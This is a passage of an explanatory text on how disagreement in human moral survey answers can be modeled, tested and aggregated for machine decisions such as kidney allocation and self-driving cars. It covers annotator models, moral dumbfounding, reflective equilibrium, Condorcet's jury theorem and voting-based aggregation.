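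Kim and colleagues fitted the model to each respondent's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. It predicted them better than a model with the same weights for everyone. This is good evidence of lasting differences between respondents, since random errors in the first eight answers would not help to predict the last five. The model also did better than models fitted to each respondent alone, and its accuracy rose as the number of respondents grew from 4 to 128.

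Response times suggest that much of the remaining variation comes from hard choices. In a sample of 1,727 American users, response times were longer for scenarios where the model's prediction was close to 50–50, a pattern that random clicking would not produce.

A bell curve is a poor description of a divided population. The two camps in the earlier waiting-time example, with weights of +2 and −2, would appear as a wide curve centered at 0.8, where nobody is. A *latent-class model* instead assumes a small number of groups, each with its own weights, and estimates the groups' sizes without knowing in advance who belongs to which. The probability of all of one person's answers $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is

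$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid w_k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of people in group $k$ and $w_k$ is that group's weights. The two-camp calculation for S2C1 is the simplest case. It also gives the probability that a particular person belongs to a camp. Someone who picks B once has a 74% chance of preferring B, and someone who picks B on two occasions has a 94% chance.

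*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) uses a mixture model for group decisions about which patient should get a kidney. The model draws one of two sets of weights for each vote, so it predicts how a random member of the group will vote without assigning any person a fixed set. When trained on votes from 100 people, it predicted new votes barely better than a model with a single set of weights. This may be because the respondents had similar priorities. Most favored younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents.

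### Respondents who would rather toss a coin

Both camps in the S2C1 calculation may include people who would have preferred not to choose. To test how much a forced choice hides, McElfresh and colleagues gave two groups the same 15 kidney questions. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin".

| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
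|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83% | 17% | – |
| Allowed to flip | 62% | 8% | 30% |

When people had to choose a patient, 83% chose the more popular one. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, that patient gets 77% if the coin flips are split evenly and 89% if they are ignored. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the coin flips would have become votes for the more popular patient under a forced choice. Analysts often assume that people are indecisive only when the options seem equally good, but in that case the even split should have matched the forced result.

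The figures also imply that about half of the dissent in the forced group came from people who would rather have flipped. An analyst who saw only the forced answers would interpret all of the 17% as a preference against the majority.

McElfresh and colleagues then built models in which a respondent gives a score to each of three answers. With $S_1$ and $S_2$ for the two patients and $S_0$ for the coin, the probability of answer $r$ is

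$$P(r)=\frac{e^{S_r}}{e^{S_0}+e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}$$

The models differ in what leads people to flip the coin. In one, $S_1$ is patient A's lead over patient B, $S_2$ is the same number with the opposite sign, and $S_0$ is a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1, a person flips 58% of the time when the patients tie and 12% of the time when one leads by 3. In other models, people flip when both patients seem very deserving, when neither does, when neither is better on every feature, or, in one model, when the patients are far apart.

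No single explanation fitted most people. In a larger survey, 106 respondents used the coin at least once. The model based on small differences fitted best for 29 of them, and the one based on two deserving patients fitted best for 22. For another 30, the best fit was a neural network, which doesn't explain their choices. Each fit used only 20 answers, so many people could be in the wrong category.

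Two of the models also predicted forced choices better than the ordinary logistic formula, which McElfresh and colleagues take as a sign that indecision influences people even when they cannot express it. A possible simpler explanation is that these two models can represent firmer preferences, because they count the difference between the patients twice and the researchers limited every weight to between −1 and 1. The models that count the difference once did no better than the ordinary formula. The experiment with two groups is stronger evidence that forced choices hide indecision.

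People who choose a coin flip can also have different attitudes, such as seeing a tie or refusing to rank two lives. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how language models choose between kidney patients, varied the wording of the third option, for example to "Both patients deserve the kidney". Surveys of people could use such wordings to distinguish these attitudes.

### When a model counts every dissenter as mistaken

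Annotators who label data for machine learning often disagree, and many statistical models for correcting their errors are based on one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It assumes that each question has one true answer and that each annotator has their own error rates. The procedure starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and uses it to estimate how often each annotator is wrong. It then weights the annotators' votes by those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

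In a simple version with two equally common answers, the vote of an annotator who is right with probability $a$ has a weight of

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so it would take six of the less accurate annotators to outvote one of the more accurate ones. This weighting makes sense when the question has a correct answer, such as whether a photograph shows a cat.

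Suppose an analyst applies the method to many pairs like S2C1, with the same two camps on opposite sides each time. The method will treat the larger camp's preferences as the truth and estimate that members of the smaller camp are right only 14% of the time. Their weight is then −1.80, so their votes for B count as evidence for A. If half of the pairs are easy ones on which everyone agrees, this estimate rises to 57%, and each member of the smaller camp has about a tenth of the influence of someone in the larger camp. Some later versions also estimate each question's difficulty. They could rate S2C1 as hard, but they would still assume that it had one right answer.

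Chew and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the truth differ between annotators:

$$\mu_{ij}=\mu_j+\delta_{ij}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the shared interpretation of item $j$, and $\delta_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s lasting departure from it. In this model, the item's difficulty, the annotator's habits and the annotator's momentary lapses each affect the recorded label separately.

They also propose a test of whether a dataset has one truth or several, for use when annotators have judged each other's labels. A statistical model estimates how much the chance of approval varies between items, labelers, judges, and pairs of people. If most of the variation is between items, they favor assuming a single truth. If some pairs consistently approve of each other's labels more than others do, they favor assuming several.

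This test could mislead when applied to moral judgments. In a survey that mixes easy and divisive scenarios, approval will be high on the easy ones and low on the divisive ones even if nobody makes an error. Much of the variation will then be between items, even though all the disagreement is about values. The pairwise pattern is a better clue, if the survey includes enough divisive scenarios to reveal it.

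Information about annotators' backgrounds can also help separate errors from disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a model that uses this information to remove careless labels but keep systematic disagreements between groups of annotators. On artificial data with such disagreements, it recovered the true labels better than traditional methods. But it needs groups that match the disagreement. Age, gender, income, politics and religion did not divide Moral Machine users into groups with opposite preferences, so the model could still treat a minority view spread across those groups as noise.

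### Modeling each annotator

Other methods avoid the problem by predicting each annotator's answers separately. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes a neural network with one shared representation of the task and a separate output for each annotator. This network predicted the group's labels at least as well as one trained only on majority votes. A related method, jury learning, draws a panel from the modeled annotators and uses the panel's collective decision.

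Models trained only on combined labels tend to have low confidence on items that annotators disagree about, and researchers have often concluded that those items are mislabeled. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is combining the labels, because models trained on separate annotators' labels were more confident about the same items. But this confidence is only indirect evidence that the labels are right, since a model can also learn an annotator's mistakes with confidence.

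*Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) scores a model separately for each annotator and then averages the scores, so someone who labeled few items counts as much as someone who labeled many. This protects people with unusual views, but it protects careless annotators equally.

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes *disagreement deconvolution*, which addresses carelessness by estimating each annotator's stable opinion and scoring the model against that. If the two-camp estimate for S2C1 is right, a unified model that always picked A would match 63% of the recorded answers and 68% of people's preferred answers, while a perfect individual model would match 86% of the recorded answers and all of the preferred ones. The individual model's shortfall on the recorded answers comes entirely from errors, while most of the unified model's comes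 from lasting disagreement.

### Asking people to check their own reasons

Asking a person the same question repeatedly shows which answer they usually give, but that answer can rest on a misunderstanding, and a different one is not always an error. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to judge their own earlier answers. Four annotators had labeled 500 pairs of sentences for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the second sentence is true, false or undetermined if the first is true. They could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each.

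At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

In one item, according to the first sentence, a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and according to the second, preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the context mentions cents and not dollars, but later rejected that reason. Two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a vote among them would have kept the label even though the annotator who gave it no longer defended it.

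| | All labels | Author still accepts the reason | Most of the others accept the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with reasons | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Some of the original disagreement was error, since alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when only labels that their annotators still accepted remained. But items still had 1.5 different labels on average, so considerable variation persisted. The further rise to 0.69 is weaker evidence of error because it comes from removing labels that most other people rejected, which tends to increase agreement whether or not those labels were mistakes.

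Annotators may also have rejected their own labels because they changed their minds. They read everyone's reasons before judging their own labels, and a colleague's good argument could have persuaded them. The original label would then have expressed their view at the time.

*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reanalyzes the four annotators' work and finds that they also differ in how often they use each label and how they write their explanations. *EVADE* (2025) explores whether language models can generate and check the reasons in place of annotators. A model may be able to spot a reason that does not support its label, but only the annotator can say whether they meant to choose that label.

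This procedure appears to need no new mathematics for use with kidney patients. Ruth would see her choice of patient K and her reason, that K would gain more years of life, among other people's choices and reasons. If she rejected her own reason, the choice would count as an error. She could also accept that Omar's reason, that a child depends on L, makes sense and still choose K. Each would then understand the other's view without sharing it, which a value difference requires.

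### Twenty people explain their kidney choices

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans, asking them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. The participants said which facts about patients should matter, then chose one patient from each pair they were shown and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from the study by Boerstler and colleagues, with the patients' criminal records added. Patient A was chosen by 14 of the 20 participants in the pair that matches S2C1 and by 12 in the pair that matches S2C2.

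People who chose the same patient often reached that decision differently. In the S2C1 pair, one participant ignored work hours and waiting time, saw that everything else favored A, and decided quickly. Another gave A three points and B two, and gave more weight to dependents and years of life. A third considered only whether each patient had dependents, not how many, dismissed the two-year difference in waiting time as small, and decided based on years of life. All three chose A, but a longer wait for B might change the third participant's choice without changing the first's.

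Participants also gave weight to the same feature for different reasons. Some counted waiting time because they thought a long wait meant a more urgent need, some because they thought it meant more suffering on dialysis, and some because they thought people should take turns. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average, so several counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot represent. A hierarchical model that assumes a weighted sum would misclassify some of their deliberate choices as noise.

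Some disagreements may have been about facts. One participant chose A in the S2C2 pair partly because ten more years of life could take A's dependent from childhood to adulthood. The description did not say that the dependent was a child, and in the original study the dependents were elderly. Others disagreed about whether having dependents makes a patient more likely to look after the new kidney. Better information might settle such disputes, but in repeated choices they would look as lasting as a conflict of values.

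Four participants changed their minds about a feature while explaining themselves. One had said that work hours should not matter, then noticed while comparing two patients that the ability to work might indicate quality of life. In a survey, that person's answers would have become inconsistent, and an analyst could not have told whether the person had found a new reason or stopped paying attention. Six of the 20 were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients could change their minds.

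Interviews also have weaknesses. Twenty people are too few to estimate how many people share a view, and talking about a choice can change it. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Most liked the idea of giving each feature a weight but could not say what the weights were.

A larger study could combine the two methods by finding respondents who departed from their usual answer on a pair such as S2C1, showing them both answers, and asking which one they stand by and why. An answer they say came from a misreading is an error, while one they abandoned for a stated reason may reflect a change of view. Someone who stands by both answers may have no settled view about that pair, and the analyst should not assign them to either camp.

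## What surprising answers and minority views are evidence of

Hugo, another invented respondent, always gives the kidney to a 70-year-old rather than to an otherwise identical 30-year-old. Most other respondents choose the younger patient. Hugo takes his time, passes the attention checks and answers the same way in every session. Asking him again would confirm that he is in the minority but not show why, because at least six explanations fit his answers.

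| Explanation | What might be going on | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood case | Hugo reads the ages as how long each patient would live after a transplant | Ask him to describe the case in his own words |
| Different factual belief | He thinks a 30-year-old can safely wait for another kidney | Give him the medical evidence and ask again |
| Rejection of the question | He objects to choosing by age and picks the less popular patient in protest | Let him decline to choose, and ask why |
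| Bias | He is 70 and sides with people like himself | Ask about a 20-year-old and a 40-year-old |
| Different value | He thinks people who have contributed for longer have a stronger claim | See whether he keeps the answer through the other tests and applies the same value elsewhere |
| Mistaken majority | Most people give old people's lives too little weight | Put the majority's answers through the same tests and compare the arguments |

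The last two explanations can both be true. A researcher can establish that Hugo holds an unusual value, but only a moral argument can show that the value is wrong. Analysts also tend to look for misreadings and bias only in answers that surprise them, even though a 30-year-old who picks the younger patient has as much personal stake as Hugo.

### Protest answers about a robotic train

Danielson (2015), in *Surprising judgments about robot drivers*, reports a survey in which many respondents rejected the question. His online platform, N-Reasons, asked people to answer Yes, Neutral or No and give a reason, either their own or an earlier respondent's. People who chose several reasons split their vote between them. In one question, a robotic controller could not stop a train heading for five people, but could divert it onto a track where it would kill one.

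An earlier study that Danielson cites found that around 90% of people approve of a human bystander diverting the trolley. In his survey, only 37% supported diverting a robotic train (307.7 votes for Yes, 309.8 for Neutral and 216.4 for No).

Many of the reasons had nothing to do with whether one death is better than five. In one class of 22 students, 18.4 votes went to a reason objecting that the real question was who was running such a dangerous facility, and that the robot should stop the train. In a group of 118 experts, 30 chose No because any competent engineer would have designed the train to stop in an emergency. Danielson's team at first treated such answers as protest votes and gave the question little weight in several papers.

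If a model builder dropped the Neutral votes, the rest would divide 59% to 41% in favor of diverting. The 41% includes the engineers' complaint, so the split is not purely the moral disagreement over sacrificing one person to save five that it appears to be. Removing the Neutral option would not solve the problem either, because people had already voted No in protest.

Even votes that did address the dilemma were hard to interpret. Some respondents blamed the people on the tracks. One popular reason for Yes was that all six had been foolish to walk there, so the controller should minimize the loss. A popular reason for No was that the five had accepted the risk of a train, while the man on the unused track had not. As Danielson points out, these two groups may agree about the ethics and disagree only about which victims were at fault. A model fitted to the votes would count them as holding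 opposing moral views.

In a separate survey, 73 people answered the human version of the dilemma. Of these, 36 supported a Yes answer because the bystander could also shout a warning to the person on the side track. They expected to save all six people, so their answer is weak evidence that they would accept killing one. Nobody in this survey blamed the victims, which Danielson takes as a sign that people shift blame onto humans when a machine decides.

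The comparison is tentative because the two surveys recruited different kinds of people and placed the dilemma among different questions. Respondents could also see the reasons others had already given and how many votes each had received, so one well-written protest could attract many followers. The protests are still useful to the builder as evidence that people expect designers to prevent such emergencies, but they don't help much in deciding which track to choose.

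### Verdicts that people cannot defend

Asking for reasons works only if people can state the reasons they have. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that they often can't. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) describes people who stick to a moral verdict they can't support. In the best-known test, students read about a college-age brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer then challenged every objection by pointing out that the story ruled out harm.

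At first, only 20% of the 31 students said the siblings' behavior was acceptable, and 32% said so by the end. Many of the rest ran out of arguments but insisted it was simply wrong. Haidt concluded that moral judgments usually come from a quick intuition, and that people look for reasons afterwards.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the interview had kept the students from stating reasons they did have. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret scored 83, but the claims that their relationship would not suffer and that nothing bad would follow for anyone scored 25 and 20.

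They then interviewed another 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved. The interviewer told 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their verdict, but the students now gave far fewer reasons, and most of those who disapproved chose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. By Haidt's criteria they were dumbfounded. Yet none of the 21 believed the affair would be free of bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict, most explained that they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm were possible.

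In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who really had no reason to object. Of 53 students, 14 believed both that the siblings had caused no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody is harmed. Four of these 14 disapproved anyway. After interviews about the inconsistency, one changed her verdict, another changed her principle, and a third said he had only meant that society disapproves, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

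McHugh, McGann and colleagues object in *Reasons or rationalizations* that those interviews also pressured people, this time to look consistent. They also argue that endorsing a reason on a questionnaire does not show that a person's verdict rests on it. They therefore counted a reason only if the person had also stated it unprompted and, in a second study, had applied it consistently to other situations. By that standard they again found dumbfounded people. Their earlier experiments, reported in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), found rates of 20% in a college sample and 16% in an online one, counting only people who admitted to having no reasons.

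The choice of denominator accounts for part of this dispute. About 36 of Royzman and colleagues' 53 students disapproved of the siblings, so the four without a recorded reason were about one in nine of those whose verdict needed defending. Lecture notes also titled *Moral Dumbfounding* cite another finding that supports Haidt. People doing a distracting mental task were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts stayed the same. This fits the idea that the reasoning comes after the verdict, though distraction might also just make it harder to put an existing reason into words.

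The safest lesson for a model builder is to ask what people believe about the facts of a case as well as how they judge it. The students had quietly rejected part of the story, much as Danielson's respondents refused to accept that the train could not stop. People also disown reasons that they still hold, which is a problem for any procedure that treats an answer as an error once the person who gave it stops defending it. In Haidt's experiment, the majority struggled to explain its view, so a lack of good reasons does not show that a view belongs to a minority.

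### Considered judgments and reflective equilibrium

If some answers deserve more trust than others, a builder needs a way to choose between them that does not simply favor popular ones. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls proposed relying on *considered judgments*, which are those people make in conditions favorable to good judgment. He sets aside judgments that people make hesitantly or with little confidence, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the result.

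These conditions apply to how a person reached an answer, whatever the answer is. Hugo's preference for the 70-year-old could meet them, unless he is on a waiting list himself, while a bored respondent's click on the younger patient would not. The conditions are demanding, though, because requiring confidence would remove many of the hard pairs, just as keeping only strong preferences would.

The judgments that remain are still provisional. A person looks for principles that would explain them and checks what those principles imply for other cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of. Rawls called the point at which principles and judgments fit together *reflective equilibrium*. He also wanted people to consider rival principles and the arguments for them, since otherwise they might only make their original opinions more consistent.

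Suppose Hugo explains his choices with the principle that a kidney should go to whoever would die soonest without it. The researcher then describes a 30-year-old who has a month to live and a 70-year-old who could wait for years. If Hugo picks the 30-year-old, his choice fits the principle, and his earlier choices probably rested on a belief that older patients need kidneys more urgently. The researcher can check that belief against medical data. If he still picks the 70-year-old, he has to give up either that choice or the principle. He may find that he cares about what people have contributed, or he may find no principle he is willing to defend and drop his original answer.

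Ethicists using GenEth go through part of this process when the system prompts them to resolve contradictory verdicts, but reflective equilibrium also allows a principle to overturn a verdict that contradicts no other verdict. Danielson had a group version in mind, and hoped that showing respondents everyone's reasons and vote counts would lead each of them to take all the others into account when choosing. Respondents see arguments they had not thought of, but they also see which answer is popular and may follow the crowd without being persuaded.

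A person can reach equilibrium and still be wrong, since a prejudice may fit with the rest of her opinions. Two people can also reach different equilibria: Ruth and Omar could each reflect for years and still disagree about how to weigh a decade of life against a dependent child. The equilibrium someone reaches may even depend on the order in which she considers the cases. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the order affected which principles philosophers endorsed. The method is therefore better at identifying answers that people would reject after reflection than at settling who is right.

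### Whether any disagreement would survive

Philosophers have long argued over how much disagreement would remain if everyone judged under ideal conditions. Their main concern is *moral realism*, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. John Mackie attacked it in 1977 with an argument from the variety of moral codes. He conceded that scientists disagree too, but said they do so because they draw inferences from inadequate evidence. Moral codes, by contrast, seem to follow ways of life. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. Mackie thought this explained the variety of moral codes better than the idea that most societies perceive the same objective values badly.

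The argument from disagreement against moral realism is weaker than it first appears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), Mackie's explanation that moral codes reflect ways of life is neutral, because it could hold whether or not there are moral truths. It removes a reason to believe in such truths if they are not needed to explain why people hold their moral views. To count disagreement directly against realism, a critic has to add that people could discover the truths under good conditions and would then agree.

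Realists reply that conditions are rarely good. Some disagreements are only apparent, as when two societies judge polygamy differently because their circumstances differ. Others come from factual disputes, such as whether the death penalty deters murder. Self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic thought could account for many more. The philosopher Derek Parfit added that people have pursued ethics independently of religion for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement. These replies take most of the explanations the table gives for Hugo's answers and apply them to whole societies.

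John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that some moral disagreement would remain even after factual ignorance and other distortions were corrected. They relied on research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett into why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attributed the difference to a culture of honor, which permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many settlers in the South had come from herding regions, where a reputation for retaliation protected a family's animals from thieves. Doris and Plakias saw no factual ignorance or other obvious distortion that would explain why Southerners and Northerners disagreed about such responses.

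Proponents of the case presented it as tentative, and it has gaps. Critics answer that neither side may have examined its views systematically, so the evidence does not show that the difference would survive reflective equilibrium. The difference could also depend partly on a factual belief. Someone may approve of answering an insult with force because he thinks people who let insults pass become targets. A researcher would need to ask whether he would still approve if he were convinced that retaliation protects nobody. Richard Brandt's 1954 study of the Hopi came closer to such a test, and he concluded that differences in factual belief could not explain some basic differences between Hopi and white American attitudes. Other philosophers have disputed his conclusion.

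Each side can protect its position by adjusting the list of distortions. If every failure to agree counts as a failure to reflect properly, no evidence could show that a disagreement would last. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that philosophers have not settled what counts as a distortion. Some regard emotion, for example, as a source of error, while others think it helps people notice what matters. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a dissertation, rejects a popular attempt to explain disagreement away by claiming that both sides really share the same moral values.

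A builder doesn't have to decide whether moral realism is true. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch defends the view that moral truths exist whatever people think, and denies that disagreement undermines it. If he is right, one side of a lasting dispute may be mistaken, but the survey won't show which. On Mackie's view, there is no objective truth for either side to discover. Either way, correcting misreadings and false beliefs removes some of the disagreement, and the builder has to decide what to do about the rest.

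### What a majority proves

Many people would settle the rest by siding with the majority, on the grounds that a large group is less likely to be wrong than one dissenter. The Marquis de Condorcet gave this idea a mathematical form in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and that an odd number $n$ of judges vote independently. If each is right with probability $p$, the probability that the majority is right is

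$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ judges are right, and the sum covers every result in which most judges are right. *Condorcet's jury theorem* states that as the group grows, $P_n$ rises towards 100% if $p$ is above one half and falls towards zero if $p$ is below one half.

| Judges | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
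|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A group of 101 fairly unreliable judges can be almost always right or almost always wrong, and an analyst cannot tell which from the votes alone. Suppose 56 judges prefer patient A and 45 prefer patient B, and that both answers were equally likely to be correct before the vote. If each judge is right 60% of the time, the odds that A is correct are $(0.6/0.4)^{56-45}$, or about 86 to 1. If each is right 40% of the time, the same vote gives odds of about 86 to 1 in favor of B. To use the vote as evidence, the analyst needs a prior reason to think that people answer this kind of question correctly more than half the time.

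Sometimes there is such a reason. If the judges are estimating which patient will live longer, researchers can check their past predictions. But there are no known correct answers for checking how judges weigh a decade of life against having a dependent child. The theorem also requires that a correct answer exists, so for people who share Mackie's view, it does not apply to basic values.

Independence matters just as much. Suppose misleading descriptions affect every judge on a third of the questions, so that each judge is right only 30% of the time on those and 75% on the others. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. But a majority of 101 judges will almost always be right on two thirds of the questions and wrong on the misleading third, where the dissenters are right. The majority's success rate is about 67% instead of 98%, and adding a million more judges would not improve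 it.

A survey can influence all its respondents in the same way through a fixed order of questions, its wording, or a forced choice with no option for equal treatment. Respondents who grew up in the same culture also share assumptions. The Moral Machine's tens of millions of answers reduce random error to almost nothing, but they don't reduce error from an influence that affects everyone.

The same point affects how much attention a dissenter deserves. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that a person does not know a moral claim is true if someone else denies it and she has no more reason to think the other person is mistaken than that she is. McGrath makes an exception for outliers, because she considers their isolation a reason to doubt them whatever their credentials. This is sensible if the people in the majority reached their view separately. If they all absorbed it from the same source,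 their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion, and the outlier may be the only one who has examined the question. Opponents of slavery were once outliers in many societies.

### Agreement across ethical schools

Agreement would be more convincing among people who reason from different starting points, because they are less likely to share the same mistakes. In *Morality on the road*, Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025) looked for such agreement among 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, using everyday driving decisions instead of fatal crashes.

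In one story, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school and running late. The traffic light turns yellow, and the parent either stops or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the other story, a man is taking his mother's cat to an animal hospital. Each story had eight versions, one for each combination of the driver's character, the action and the outcome. Every participant read one version of each story and rated from 1 to 10 how acceptable the driver's behavior was.

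Character, action and outcome all affected the rating. Across both stories, obeying the traffic rules raised it by 2.7 points on average, and a good outcome raised it by 1.1. Pflanzer and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between ethical schools in how participants weighed the three factors. They had predicted that virtue ethicists would give the most weight to character, deontologists (who judge actions by duties and rules) to the driver's action, and utilitarians to the outcome.

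Veljko Dubljević, one of the researchers, said in the AlphaGalileo press release *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions* that whatever their school, the philosophers "all reached the same conclusions". The paper does not support such a strong claim. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, particularly with groups this small. Only 37 participants counted as deontologists, fewer than five for each version of a story.

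It is also unclear how different the schools were. The researchers asked participants to rate the importance of 11 considerations from 1 to 7, and a computer grouped participants with similar answers into three schools. The researchers did not ask participants which theory they accepted.

| Group | People | Importance of character | Importance of duties and rules | Importance of happiness and suffering |
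|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 159 | 6.02 | 5.47 | 5.93 |
| Deontology | 37 | 4.78 | 5.15 | 3.75 |
| Utilitarianism | 78 | 4.37 | 3.60 | 5.53 |

The virtue ethicists, who made up more than half of the sample, rated duties more highly than the deontologists did and happiness more highly than the utilitarians did. They thought everything on the list was important, so it is not surprising that they didn't weigh the driver's character differently from the other groups.

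Pflanzer and colleagues report more variation within philosophical schools than between them, and take this as a sign of shared intuitions that could support widely acceptable rules for self-driving cars. But variation within schools is also disagreement, except for whatever part is error. In the school story, the version people read and the philosophical school they belonged to explained about half of the variation in ratings. The other half was between members of the same school who had read the same version. The same factors explained only about 8% of the variation in the cat story, which the researchers left out when they repeated their tests. Philosophers could still disagree a lot as individuals, even if knowing their schools may not help to predict their ratings.

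The researchers also removed 32 people who gave the same rating to every item in a set, because they assumed these people were careless, though they acknowledge that some may have had firm convictions. All the drivers in the study were human, and two of the three factors do not transfer easily to a self-driving car, which has no loving or abusive character and has to act before it knows the outcome. Obedience to traffic rules transfers best. It had the largest effect on the ratings, and the law already requires it.

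## What can be built where people agree only in part

After a builder has corrected misreadings and false beliefs, some disagreement will remain, and the machine still has to act. The builder can hold a vote among models of the respondents, restrict the machine to cases on which people agree, let users choose their own settings, or impose rules that override people's preferences. None of these designs requires everyone to agree on every case, but each depends on some narrower kind of consistency.

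### A vote among models of the voters

The voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues designed for self-driving cars has four steps:

1. Data collection. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The Moral Machine supplied 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, about 14 each.
2. Learning. A computer fits a set of weights to each voter's answers.
3. Summarization. The computer averages all the voters' weights into a single set.
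4. Aggregation. In an emergency, the car uses the averaged weights to estimate how voters would rank the available options, then applies a voting rule to those rankings.

The third step saves time, because a car with a split second to act cannot consult 1.3 million models. The fourth requires choosing a voting rule. *Plurality* picks the option that the most voters rank first. The *Borda count* gives points by position, so with three options a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. The two rules can pick different winners from the same rankings.

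Noothigattu and colleagues avoid having to choose by using a condition they call *swap-dominance*. Take any ranking that puts option a above option b, and exchange the two while leaving everything else in place. Option a swap-dominates b if the original ranking always has at least as many supporters as the altered one. In this example with 100 voters, a swap-dominates b because the number on the left is larger in every row:

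| Ranking with a above b | Voters | Same ranking with a and b exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 30 | b, a, c | 20 |
| a, c, b | 20 | b, c, a | 10 |
| c, a, b | 12 | c, b, a | 8 |

Option a also swap-dominates c, so it must win or tie under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalizes an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Plurality, the Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions.

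With the averaged model, the option with the highest score always swap-dominates the others, so the car can score each option and pick the highest without using a voting rule.

However, the rankings in this proof come from the averaged model, which describes the whole population as random variation around one set of scores. A divided population may look different. Suppose 55 voters rank the options a, b, c and the other 45 rank them b, c, a. Neither a nor b swap-dominates the other. Plurality elects a, with 55 first places, while the Borda count elects b, with 145 points to 110. Averaging the weights makes the choice between these results without anyone noticing.

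*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* reaches similar results with weaker conditions than swap-dominance, such as a majority preferring a to b. Many voting rules then select the same option, and a designer can justify the decision by citing the merits of all of them. But majority preferences can form a cycle, and the result applies only to models that rule cycles out. The justification therefore depends on the assumption that the population's preferences fit such a model.

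Averaging makes the car's own choices consistent. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a car using the averaged weights never switches from one available option to another just because other options are removed. The Borda count can switch in this way. Suppose one voter ranks five options x, u, v, y, w and another ranks them y, w, x, u, v. Under the Borda count, x beats y by 6 points to 5. If u and v are removed, y beats x by 3 points to 2, although neither voter has changed their mind about x or y.

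### How well the voting system works

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the learning step on simulated voters, whose true weights they knew. With 10 features and 30 comparisons per voter, a Borda vote using the learned weights picked the same winner as one using the true weights in 84.3% of cases. Agreement rose to 92.4% with 100 comparisons per voter, but fell to 74.6% with 20 features and 30 comparisons. The Moral Machine model has 23 features and about 14 comparisons per voter, so many of its individual models are probably poor. The researchers acknowledge this but expect much of the noise to cancel when they combine the models.

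In a test on 3,000 sets of Moral Machine options, the averaged model made the same choice as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with that vote, whether or not the individual models represent the voters well.

A related project had better data. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, to decide which organization should receive each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of their preferences predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

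A voting system can work even if its voters disagree, but each voter's answers must be stable and coherent enough for a model to reproduce. This is easier to achieve with a small group of informed people than with visitors to a website.

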